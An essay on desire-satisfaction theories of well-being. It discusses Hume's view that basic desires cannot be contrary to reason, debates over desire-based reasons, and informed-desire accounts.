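# Desire Satisfaction, the Good Life, and Preferences as a Guide to Value

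## What it means to say that a good life is getting what you want

Desire theories of well-being hold that a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants. Philosophers also call the view preferentism or desire satisfactionism, and many economists rely on a version of it when they judge a policy by how far it gives people what they prefer. Its main rivals are hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, and objective list theories, which hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Critics object that people can want things by mistake, that they learn to want less when little is available, and that other people can instill desires in them.

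Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds this idea in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles, who argues against Socrates, claims that anyone who would truly live should let his desires grow as large as they can and then satisfy them. Ancient and medieval writers mostly brought the view up to reject it. It became a leading theory only in the twentieth century, and economists had a large part in that.

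Well-being here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which is different from how moral or admirable the life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, while whether giving it was good for the giver remains an open question. So a desire theorist can think that a contented swindler's life goes well for him and still think that his swindling is wrong.

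### Wanting something for its own sake

Most philosophers think of a desire as directed at a state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Owning a cup of tea that she never drinks presumably would not satisfy her desire, and neither would drinking one in ten years. Her desire is probably that she drink some tea soon, and it is satisfied if and when that happens.

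This definition does not mention feelings. If a woman wants her brother to pass his exam, her desire is satisfied the moment he passes, even if the news takes a week to reach her and she is in a bad mood when it does. Getting what one wants often brings the pleasant feeling that the word "satisfaction" suggests, but theories of this family do not require it, as Fumagalli (2025) stresses in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

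To have a preference is to want one option more than another. The economist John Harsanyi thought philosophers paid too little attention to the difference between preferences and desires. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he points out that one can define a desire in terms of a preference (Jack desires coffee if he prefers having coffee to not having it), but that a list of Jack's desires does not settle his priorities. Someone who knows only that Jack wants coffee and also wants to sleep cannot tell which he would rather have.

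Desire theorists usually count only some desires. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip planned. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. She got what she wanted, but it did her no good. The usual remedy is to count only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake rather than as a means. Her basic desire was perhaps to enjoy a week's skiing, and it went unsatisfied. Heathwood suspects that this restriction has a drawback. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when they come, though he may want them only for what they will lead to. A defender could answer that the father also wants his son to do well for its own sake, since people often want something both for itself and as a means.

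Basic desires in this sense are different from basic needs. A supporter's wish that her football club win can be a basic desire although nobody needs it, and people need water and shelter whether or not they think about them. Harsanyi uses "basic desires" differently, for the desires that nearly all human beings share, such as those for health, friendship and security.

### Adding up a life

In its simplest form the theory is a piece of bookkeeping. Take all the basic desires that a person has in the course of her life, weight each by its strength, and then:

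well-being = (total strength of her satisfied basic desires) − (total strength of her frustrated basic desires)

Imagine Ines, who at twenty can either stay in her home town or leave to study glaciers. Some of her desires would be the same in both lives, but she would acquire others in only one.

| What Ines wants for its own sake | Strength | Life at home | Life on the ice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
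| To live near her sister | 8 | +8 | −8 |
| To see Antarctica | 4 | −4 | +4 |
| To keep her grandfather's orchard alive | 3 | +3 | no such desire |
| That the local football club win promotion | 3 | +3 | no such desire |
| To understand how ice sheets move | 9 | no such desire | +9 |
| Total | | 10 | 5 |

On the simple theory, Ines is better off staying. An onlooker may think glaciology a worthier pursuit than following a football club, but on this theory a desire counts only by its strength.

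On the most common account, one desire is stronger than another if the person would act on it when she believed she could satisfy only one of the two, other things being equal. This ranks her desires but doesn't show how much stronger one is than another. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive magnitudes from preferences among gambles. If Ines is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Antarctica and a coin toss that lets her live near her sister on heads and gives her neither on tails, then her desire to live near her sister is twice as strong as her desire for the trip, which is why the table has 8 and 4. The method works only if her preferences are reasonably consistent, and it fixes only the proportions among one person's desires at one time. The table assumes a common unit, but the method does not establish that a point in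 the life on the ice is worth a point in the life at home, let alone that Ines's 8 equals her neighbour's 8.

Strength alone may also be the wrong measure of how much a desire counts. In *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* (2023), Mariqueo-Russell argues that a simple version of the theory misjudges fleeting and long-standing desires, and proposes that a desire's weight should depend on both its average strength and how long the person holds it. Ines's wish to be near her sister, if she held it for fifty years, would then count for much more than an equally strong desire that lasted a month.

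The theory has to count a person's desires over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being describes a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head, and at that moment he wants above all to pull the trigger and punish her. If only present desires counted, the theory would give the terrible answer that pulling the trigger is best for him. Once it also counts the desires he would go on to have and satisfy, putting the gun down is far better for him.

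On another version of the theory, called the global version, the best life for a person is the whole life she most wants to lead. Ines might compare the two lives in the table and prefer the one on the ice, even with the distance from her sister. That life would then be better for her, despite having half the score. She can consistently prefer a life with less desire satisfaction, because she need not care about having a large total of satisfied desires.

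Social scientists often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the theory behind such questions is indistinguishable from the global desire theory. That theory has trouble accounting for people who have no desire about their life as a whole. Some live from day to day and never form one, and infants cannot, yet their lives can plainly go well or badly. Adding up the satisfaction of particular desires avoids this problem. It is also unclear why a person's desire about their whole life should always override everything else they want when the two conflict. Ines might form hers in one evening at twenty, while the desires in the table would occupy her for decades.

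### Why the view attracts people

Much of the appeal of desire theories comes from dissatisfaction with hedonism. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, with no risk of a breakdown. Someone attached to it might experience writing a great novel without knowing that she was on a machine. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a bad mistake, because people want to do certain things and to be a certain way, and the machine "limits us to a man-made reality". If only pleasure mattered, it is hard to see why plugging in would be a mistake.

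A desire theorist can explain this. The would-be novelist wants to write a great novel, not just to believe she has. On the machine she writes nothing, so her desire is frustrated however delighted she feels. Harsanyi makes the same point without the machine, arguing that people do not want to live in a fool's paradise. They want real love and real success, even if an illusion of them would feel no different.

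Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who are absorbed in their work and friendships. A hedonist should therefore expect people to come to care about real work and real friends, and to be averse to the experience machine, even if pleasure is all that is good for them. That aversion would then be a useful habit of mind but poor evidence about value. The entry on well-being calls this the hedonist's strongest argument and says that philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of the machine.

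Even if we trust our reluctance to plug into the experience machine, it is stronger evidence against hedonism than for the desire theory, because objective list theorists can explain it too. They hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants them, and on the machine she has no real friends and achieves nothing. Some of them say that things belong on the list because they develop our distinctive capacities as humans. The desire and objective list theories disagree about someone who knows all about the machine and wants only pleasant experiences from life, since a desire theorist has to tell him to plug in.

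The view's other great attraction is that it makes what is good for a person depend on what she herself wants. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that nothing is good in itself for a person unless it is connected to something that would appeal to her, at least if she were thinking rationally and knew what she was dealing with. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Nearly everyone wants friends and some understanding of the world, which would explain why those seem good for everybody. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they would not benefit the rare person who has no interest in them as that they would.

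I think Railton's thought, as far as it goes, supports less than the full theory.

 

If nothing is good for a person unless it could engage her, then wanting is necessary for benefit. It does not follow that getting whatever she wants is good for her. Defenders of hybrid theories accept that wanting is necessary and add that the thing wanted must also be worth having.

### How economists came to preferences

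The early utilitarians thought of "utility" as a quantity of happiness, and so did the economists who adopted the word. A.C. Pigou, a founder of welfare economics, wrote in 1920 that "the elements of welfare are states of consciousness". Because he needed something he could measure, he proposed to measure those states indirectly, through money. He took what a person will pay for a thing as a sign of how much he wants it, and how much he wants it as a rough guide to how it will affect his state of mind.

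Later economists kept the utility function but stopped using it to measure happiness. After Vilfredo Pareto, and especially after John Hicks's work of 1939, it became a mathematical representation of a person's preferences. Harsanyi gives two reasons for the change. It freed economists from an outdated psychology in which people do everything for pleasure, and it let them work from a person's choices, which anyone can observe, rather than her happiness, which only she can observe. He adds that choices do not always show what people really prefer. By 1977 Harsanyi had turned the practice into a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The political theorist de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, calls this answer both disturbing and immensely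 influential in welfare economics.

Neither of Harsanyi's reasons for the change shows that his principle is true. Choices are easy to observe, but that would be an equally good reason to measure them if only happiness mattered. Some economists, as Fumagalli notes, avoid the issue by using "welfare" as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. They can then say that a policy that satisfies more preferences raises welfare, but that alone doesn't give anyone a reason to want the policy.

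### What makes a life good, and what is a sign of it

Given the same data, Pigou and the Harsanyi of 1977 could have recommended the same policy, but they would have meant different things by it. Harsanyi's principle is a form of the constitutive claim that satisfying a person's desires is what makes her life go well. Pigou's practice rests on the evidential claim that what people want is a sign of what is good for them, which is itself something else.

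According to the constitutive claim, things are good for people because people want them. Everyone in this debate can agree that friendship is good for people and that people want it, but they disagree about which fact explains the other. T.M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, holds that people want friends because they understand that friendship is good for them. Harsanyi replies that friendship is good for people because they want it. He asks us to imagine solitary creatures who have no desire for company and cannot enjoy it, and argues that friendship would have no value in itself for them. That seems right, but a hedonist will say that friendship is worthless to these creatures because they cannot enjoy it, and that the missing desire is irrelevant.

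The best-known modern statement of the evidential claim is Hausman and McPherson's *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009). They deny that well-being is preference satisfaction, since people do not always aim at their own good and sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they are mistaken about the facts. But they think welfare economists can still use preferences as evidence of well-being. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, and an economist who relies on this evidence need not take sides among philosophical theories of well-being.

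Satisfaction is a proxy only on the evidential claim. A proxy is something people measure or pursue in place of what matters because the two usually go together. If a man buys a useless supplement because he believes it will cure his back, his preference is a bad sign of what is good for him. But one bad sign does not refute the evidential claim, just as a false reading in direct sunlight does not show that a thermometer is useless in the shade. Hausman and McPherson need such cases to be uncommon, or at least need economists to be able to recognize them.

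The same man is not a counterexample to the constitutive claim either, but for a different reason. He wants the supplement only as a means, so satisfying that desire does not count toward his well-being, and his basic desire to be free of pain remains frustrated. To refute the simple theory, a critic needs only one clear case of a basic desire whose satisfaction does nothing for the person who has it. If David Hume was right that reason cannot correct what people want for its own sake, the critic cannot establish such a case just by calling the desire a mistake.

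Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that the evidential claim does not yet rescue welfare economics, because more work is needed to show that preferences are good evidence of well-being. It is not obvious how to do that work while staying neutral about what well-being is. Testing preferences requires some other way of telling how well a life is going, and hedonists and objective list theorists disagree about that. But they agree about many ordinary lives, such as those full of pain and loneliness, so a test could start there.

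## Why Humeans hold that basic desires cannot be mistaken

The man who buys a useless supplement for his back is mistaken about a means. It is harder to say what someone could get wrong in wanting a thing for its own sake. Suppose Ines wants her local football club to win promotion. Even if she knows everything about the club and its chances, a friend may think it a silly thing to care about. But if he calls her desire a mistake, he has to say what the mistake is. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that we cannot find one by reason. Philosophers who build on his argument are called Humeans, though Hume himself may not have been one.

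### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume tried to show that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion, his word for any emotion or desire. He was attacking the old view that reason and passion conflict and that a person ought to follow reason.

Hume first argued that reasoning alone cannot move anyone to act. People reason about abstract relations, as in mathematics, or about causes and effects. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay the debt, and without some such aim the sum would not move him to do anything. Likewise, if a man does not care whether his roof leaks, learning that a slipped tile causes leaks will not send him up a ladder. Hume concluded that the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and that reasoning only directs it. He inferred that reason cannot hold back a passion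 either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. This is why he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

His next argument bears more directly on whether a desire can be mistaken. It goes roughly like this:

1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, so a state of mind can be contrary to reason only by being false.
2. A state of mind can be false only if it represents the world as being some way.
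3. A passion does not represent anything.
4. So a passion cannot itself be contrary to reason.

Hume argues that passions represent nothing. When he is angry, he says, he no more refers to another object than when he is thirsty, or more than five feet tall. But passions often come with beliefs, and beliefs can be false. A woman may grieve for a friend who is in fact alive. Someone may long for a fruit because he believes it is delicious, and Hume says his own longing would stop as soon as anyone convinced him otherwise. People also choose means that won't achieve their ends. We may loosely call the passion unreasonable in these cases, but Hume says that, strictly, the fault is in the judgment.

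Hume thought a desire could be contrary to reason only if it involved a false belief. It is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger. It is also not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. Hume was not recommending any of these preferences. We can call the man who would sacrifice the world for his finger a monster, but on Hume's account we cannot say that he has reasoned badly.

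The claim that passions represent nothing seems to be the weak point in Hume's argument, since people are usually angry at someone and Ines's desire is certainly about a football club. Modern Humeans can reply that desires do have objects but relate to the world differently from beliefs. *Desires, Whims and Values* by Hubin cites Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention* as one source of this idea. Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man has bought margarine, he does not correct the mistake by changing the list, but a detective who had written "butter" would have to change his notes. A belief resembles the detective's notes and a desire resembles the shopping list, so Ines's desire is not false if the world fails to match it. Some philosophers doubt that this is the right way to tell beliefs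 from desires, but the contrast supports most of Hume's argument.

Fear seems to be a counterexample to Hume's first premise, that only falsehood can make a state of mind unreasonable. A man may be terrified of a spider that he knows is harmless. He believes nothing false about it, but most people would still call his fear unreasonable, because there is nothing there to be afraid of. A critic of Hume can similarly argue that some things are worth wanting, and that wanting something worthless is the wrong way to respond to it. I think the Humean's best answer is that the two cases differ. We know that danger makes fear appropriate, and a zoologist can tell us whether a spider is dangerous. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a promotion is worth wanting for its own sake. If the critic replies that some things just are worth wanting, he may be right, but he is then asserting what Humeans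 deny, much as Hume's first premise assumes what the critic denies.

### Three claims that go by Hume's name

Modern writers tend to treat three different claims as one. The first is that reason can assess how we pursue our ends, and the factual beliefs we rely on, but not what we want for its own sake. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, uses the title word for roughly this claim.

Another claim is that whenever someone has a reason to do something, she has it because of one of her desires. A "reason" here is a consideration that counts in favor of doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest basic desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a button will do it. If all reasons come from desires, he ought to press it. Philosophers who think that reasons come from what is actually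 valuable can say that he is perfectly coherent but still ought not to press it.

The third claim is that things are good only because someone wants them. The desire theory of well-being is a narrower version of this claim that covers only what is good for a person.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. She might accept the claim about reasons and think that a man who could never be brought to care about a forest has no reason to protect it. She could still reject the claim about value and think that the forest is valuable whether or not anyone cares about it. Or she might accept that no reasoning can show a basic desire to be wrong, and conclude that there are no reasons for action at all.

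It isn't clear that Hume held any of the three claims in the form that modern Humeans defend. The claim about means is an example. If a driver wants to reach Memphis and stays on a highway that goes somewhere else, Hume locates the error in the driver's belief about the road, so even the choice of means is not strictly unreasonable. The driver may be quite rational, since his intentions fit his beliefs. But people can also fail to take the means to their ends without any false belief. John Broome imagines knowing that his hotel is on fire and that he must go through the open window to survive. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. That looks like as clear a failure of practical rationality as there could be, but Hume's account cannot count it as one.

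The claim about reasons also fits Hume's text poorly. He says that choosing one's own total ruin need not be contrary to reason. A modern Humean would say that a man has strong reason to avoid ruin if it would frustrate nearly everything he wants most. On value, Hume writes that a trivial good can produce a stronger desire than "the greatest and most valuable enjoyment". If the strength of a man's desires determined how good things were for him, the good he desired more strongly would be the more valuable one.

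Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard therefore read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. On their reading, he thought that beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable but that desires, intentions and actions cannot, so there is no rational requirement even to take the means to one's ends. Kieran Setiya objected to this reading in 2004, and some of what Hume wrote does count against it. Hume says that what people mistake for reason is often a calm desire, such as a settled concern for one's children, and he praises "strength of mind", the virtue of letting calm desires prevail over violent ones. So he had a standard for criticizing people who give in to a passing temptation, even though he didn't call it a standard of reason.

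Korsgaard also thinks that Hume identified what a person wants most with what she actually does. If so, nobody could fail to pursue her strongest desire. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts this reading, because Hume explicitly says that people sometimes choose means insufficient for their ends. Because of disputes like these, Hubin calls his own position "neo-Humean" and defends it without relying on Hume's authority.

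### The case for reasons that start from desires

The modern argument is mostly about where reasons come from. Heathwood collects the main arguments in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, and several of them go back to the English philosopher Bernard Williams.

Williams thought that if something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for them to act on it. Suppose a bystander sees a child drowning in a shallow pond, and nothing he cares about would move him to help, even if he knew all the facts and thought clearly. If he still had a reason to save her, that reason could never explain anything he did. If reasons come from desires, nobody can have a reason like this, because every reason is connected to something that could move the person who has it.

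Williams also asked what we could mean by saying that the bystander has a reason to help, other than that he would want to help after thinking it through. This account would make reasons less mysterious, because desires are ordinary psychological facts that already motivate people to act, roughly as we expect reasons to do. Anyone who believes in reasons that don't depend on desires has to explain what sort of facts they are and how we could know about them.

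I find the argument about the bystander less persuasive. An opponent can say that the bystander has a reason to save the child because her survival would be good, and that he would see this if he were thinking as he should. The two sides disagree about whether thinking as he should includes caring about the child. The worry about mystery has more force. Derek Parfit, the most prominent recent defender of reasons that do not depend on desires, conceded that philosophers like him could not helpfully explain what words like "reason" mean if those words refer neither to natural features of the world nor to our attitudes.

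In 2001, James Dreier offered a different argument, adapted from a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. In Carroll's story, a Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that plainly follows from them. Achilles tries to persuade him by adding a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever without success, because the Tortoise is unwilling to infer anything from the premises he has.

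Suppose a woman intends to catch a train and believes that she must leave now to catch it, but sees no point in leaving. Giving her a further desire, to take the means to her ends, would not help, because she would fail to take the means to that end too. Dreier infers that taking the means to one's ends cannot be just another thing a person happens to want. He thinks nobody could give her a reason to do anything unless she took the means to her ends, and he concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

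The regress is real, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if someone must be disposed to take the means to her ends in order to have any reasons, this doesn't show what she has reason to do. Similarly, a person must be able to read in order to follow written instructions, but not all written instructions are about reading. Carroll's original story also suggests the opposite moral. We would normally say that the Tortoise has an excellent reason to accept the conclusion, since the premises support it, and that he is failing to respond to that reason. Someone who believes in reasons independent of desires will say the same about the bystander at the pond.

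### Whether a basic desire needs a reason behind it

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that a rule telling us to take the means to our ends could not bind us unless other norms directed us to adopt certain ends. She presents Humeans with a dilemma. If they say that whatever a person does reveals what she wants most, then she can't break the rule, so it gives her no guidance. If they distinguish between what she really wants and what she does, they have to say that she ought to pursue what she really wants, which isn't a rule about means.

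Hubin answers the part about guidance with the example of Amelia, who keeps saying things that start fights with her mother. She says them on purpose but doesn't want the fights. Since what she does conflicts with what she wants, a Humean can tell her to stop. She may even be pursuing the wrong thing. Suppose she wants a healthy relationship with her mother above all, and tries to keep the peace because she believes it will lead to one. If only standing up for herself would work, she has reason to do that instead.

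Amelia's basic desire can also be a bad one for her to have, in a sense. If a healthy relationship is out of reach, and she will keep neglecting everything else she cares about as long as she wants one, then she has reason to try to stop wanting it. Hubin can accept this because the criticism is based on her other desires. But he denies that a basic desire can be irrational in itself, whatever else the person wants.

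That leaves the question of why she ought to pursue what she wants. Parfit put the objection well when he said that theories like Hubin's "are built on sand". Suppose a man says he is doing something because it will lead to some result, and we ask why he wants that result. He may name a further result, but eventually he will reach something he wants for its own sake. If he has no reason to want it, his desire is arbitrary, and it is hard to see how it could give him a reason to do anything.

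Hubin replies with a comparison from the philosophy of law. A statute is legally valid if the legislature passed it in the way that more basic rules require. Eventually we reach a rule that a society simply accepts for deciding what counts as law. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that asking whether this ultimate rule is itself legally valid makes no more sense than asking whether the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre was really a metre long. Hubin thinks that basic desires, or at least the things a person values for their own sake, play the same part in advice about what to do. On this view, saying that it is rational for Amelia to stand up for herself just means that doing so would serve what she values. Her values don't need a further reason behind them, any more than Hart's ultimate rule needs a further law.

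This seems to me a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it implies that an action can be rational in Hubin's sense and still be terrible, just as a law can be valid and terrible. Hubin openly accepts this, and says that he would urge convinced Nazis to act against the reasons that their values give them. His "ought" evaluates an action from the point of view of the person doing it. Parfit wanted to know whether that person's ends justify anything, and Hubin answers that this kind of advice does not imply that they do.

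### Desires that seem to give no reason

Warren Quinn, another critic of the Humean view, imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this state would give him any reason to turn on a radio. He argued that if a desire is just a state that disposes people to act, it is a mystery how desires could justify anything.

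Hubin agrees with Quinn about the radios but denies that Quinn has described a desire. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings and to get tongue-tied around celebrities, but nobody thinks they value doing so. Hubin suspects that Quinn would still be dissatisfied if we added feelings such as pleasure at the thought of a radio playing and regret over missed opportunities, but these additions do make a difference. A man with these feelings sounds like an eccentric hobbyist, and it is much less odd to say he has some reason to turn on a radio when he gives up nothing by doing so.

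Fehige's theory of desire would explain the difference. On what he calls the "Hearty View", to act rationally is to look after the things dear to us, and something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully pictured it. She doesn't have to be thinking about it at the time. A father who is concentrating on a dripping tap still cares about his children, because he would be glad if he thought of their being happy. Fehige would also adjust the test for awkward cases, for example by asking how the person would feel when sober and undisturbed, so that enthusiasm produced by a drug need not count. Quinn's original man fails this test, since the thought of a playing radio doesn't please him. A hedonist may suspect, though, that the hobbyist has a reason to turn on radios only because he would enjoy it.

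In *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thought that we cannot understand him until he tells us what is desirable about having the mud, perhaps that it is a symbol of something or that he likes the smell. He could be wrong that the mud has the feature he mentions, but he must have one in mind.

A Humean can accept much of this. If the man can't say anything about what attracts him, we may reasonably doubt that he wants the mud, just as we may doubt that Quinn's man wants the radios on. That would limit what counts as a desire without showing that anyone's desire is mistaken. Anscombe's point is a problem for Humeans only if wanting something always involves thinking it good in some way, because thoughts about what is good can presumably be wrong. Humeans usually deny that it does. They say that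 the man may simply be drawn to the mud, and that when he says "I like the smell" he reports what draws him without claiming that it has value.

Hubin himself is troubled by desires that a person disowns. An addict may crave a drug and hate the craving, and a loving mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. One Humean reply is that the mother does have a reason to do it, but it is so heavily outweighed that we never notice it. Hubin compares this to being in a speeding boat and unable to tell whether a feeble second propeller is pushing the other way. He finds the reply good enough for a passing whim to jump off a cliff, but he thinks it is closer to the truth to say that the mother's urge gives her no reason at all.

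He considers restricting reasons to what a person values, but finds that this would exclude too many reasons. If he is walking home from a formal dinner in the rain and feels like stomping through the puddles, he has some reason to do it, even though puddles are not something he values. He prefers a rule on which any basic desire gives a reason unless it conflicts with the person's values. Under this rule, Ines would have a reason to follow her football club, and the mother would have no reason to harm her child. This is still a Humean view, because the mother's own attitudes disqualify her desire.

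Screening desires in this way does not rule out bizarre values. In 1984 Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as much as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that it will happen to him, and when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational. We cannot call it irrational on Hume's argument, because the man has no false beliefs.

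Humeans probably cannot say that the man has a reason to avoid the Tuesday operation because he will desperately want to avoid it once it starts. Heathwood argues that the main arguments for basing reasons on desires support only reasons that come from what a person wants now, or would want now if he thought it through. If a reason has to be able to move the man today, a desire he will have next week gives him no reason when nothing could make him care about it today. Parfit made the same point with a smoker who is indifferent to her distant future and would remain so however well informed she was. David Sobel thinks that this defines the Humean view too narrowly, and that future desires should count. If they do count, Humeans need a different argument for their view.

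Sharon Street defends the Humean position in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts. She accepts that someone with very strange values, held without confusion or inconsistency, would have reasons that we find very strange. The same would go for a man who wanted only to count blades of grass. Street thinks this is easier to believe once we imagine such people in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticizes her reading of the case, accepts her point that Parfit's man is at war with himself if his preferences flip at midnight. On Monday he will scheme to make sure his Tuesday self suffers, and on Tuesday he will bitterly regret it. This complicates his case, because some of our sense that he is irrational may come from the conflict.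 If we remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesdays either, it is no longer obvious that he is in agony.

Street's reply makes the Humean view easier to accept, but I don't think it answers Parfit's example. We can describe the conflict on Monday in full and still think that the man has a reason to choose Wednesday, because the operation on Tuesday will hurt much more. A Humean has to reject that thought or explain it away. She can do so consistently, but how much this counts against her view depends on how sure we are that someone has a reason to avoid agony next week even if he doesn't yet care about it.

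### Reasons and well-being

None of this settles whether getting what we want is good for us. Scanlon suggested that desire theories of well-being seem plausible partly because people assume that wanting something gives them a reason to pursue it. He thought this assumption was false and counted that against the theories. Heathwood is attracted to a desire theory of well-being but is also inclined to think that desires never give us reasons in the Humean's sense. He argues that the two views are consistent.

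One of Heathwood's arguments concerns timing. Richard Brandt imagined that his son, aged six, had decided to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If the son no longer wants to go when he turns fifty, putting him on the roller coaster seems to do him no good. Heathwood concludes that our actions benefit us by getting us things we will want when we have them. So whether an action benefits us depends on our later desires, while Humean reasons have to connect with what could move us now. Parfit's smoker will be worse off for smoking because of what she will want when she is ill, even if she has no Humean reason to quit.

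Heathwood's other argument is that a desire is only part of what the desire theory counts as good for a person, which is the combination of wanting something and getting it. Someone who thinks that knowledge is valuable can say that we have reason to acquire it. Knowledge requires truth, but it does not follow that we have reason to make just any proposition true. Likewise, a desire theorist can say that we have reason to bring about the combination without saying that the desire alone gives us a reason.

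This helps the desire theory with the objection about sand. A preference for chocolate over vanilla is arbitrary in the sense that there is no good reason to prefer one taste to the other. If a woman's reason to order chocolate came from the preference alone, Parfit could ask why an arbitrary state of mind should justify anything. Heathwood answers that her reason comes from the enjoyment she will get, and that enjoying something is a good state to be in. He thinks enjoyment consists partly in wanting the experience one is having, so her reason still involves desire but doesn't rest on an arbitrary desire alone.

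The inference also fails in the other direction, from the Humean view of reasons to the claim that satisfying our desires is good for us. Suppose Humeans are right about reasons, and a woman wants above all to save some strangers from a fire. She then has a strong reason to go in, even if she will die there, but it would take a further argument to show that going in is good for her. Similarly, if Hume was right that no basic desire is contrary to reason, her desire is safe from one kind of criticism, but it doesn't follow that she benefits when she gets what she wants.

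## Desires that rest on false beliefs, and the appeal to full information

Even a Humean can loosely call a desire mistaken when it rests on a false belief, such as wanting to eat a fruit that turns out to taste bad. Such desires are a problem for the simple desire theory, because a person who has the facts wrong can get what she wants and be worse off for it. Many philosophers have concluded that well-being depends on informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error.

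### Kinds of mistake

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, discusses a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted and will make him sick. He is right that the water would end his thirst but wrong about its other effects. As with the useless supplement, correcting the mistake would not change his basic desire to be rid of his thirst.

People can also have false beliefs about the thing they want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She may well want the marriage for its own sake, so a theorist cannot dismiss it as something she wants only as a means. Sobel also describes the reverse case, someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it.

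The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan monk who began his training at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of life outside, so he stays. He may understand the monastery perfectly, believe nothing false, and still have chosen the worse life. Removing false beliefs would not help him, because he lacks any idea of what the other lives would be like.

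### What a better-informed person would want

Sobel traces the usual remedy to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. The idea is that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one is better for her. Later philosophers asked what the person herself would prefer if she knew more. They usually gave her only non-evaluative facts, because if the facts included "friendship is good for you", the theory would assume part of what it was meant to explain.

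In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for single desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they might affect what she wants, without being praised, scolded or rewarded. If her desire would survive this treatment, Brandt counts it as rational. Suppose a woman has loathed dogs since one bit her in childhood. If repeatedly picturing in detail how friendly most dogs are would make her aversion fade, it is irrational by Brandt's test. If it would not, her aversion is rational, even if her friends find it odd. The test suits Humeans because it requires only that the facts cause a desire to change, not that they contradict it.

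Brandt limited the facts to those supported by the science and evidence of the person's own time. According to *Against Utilitarianism*, a survey of this literature that the writer Gwern posted on the forum LessWrong, Loeb objected that this limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives (*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, 1995). A smoker in 1900 might still have wanted cigarettes after learning everything doctors then knew, but smoking was as bad for the lungs then as it is now.

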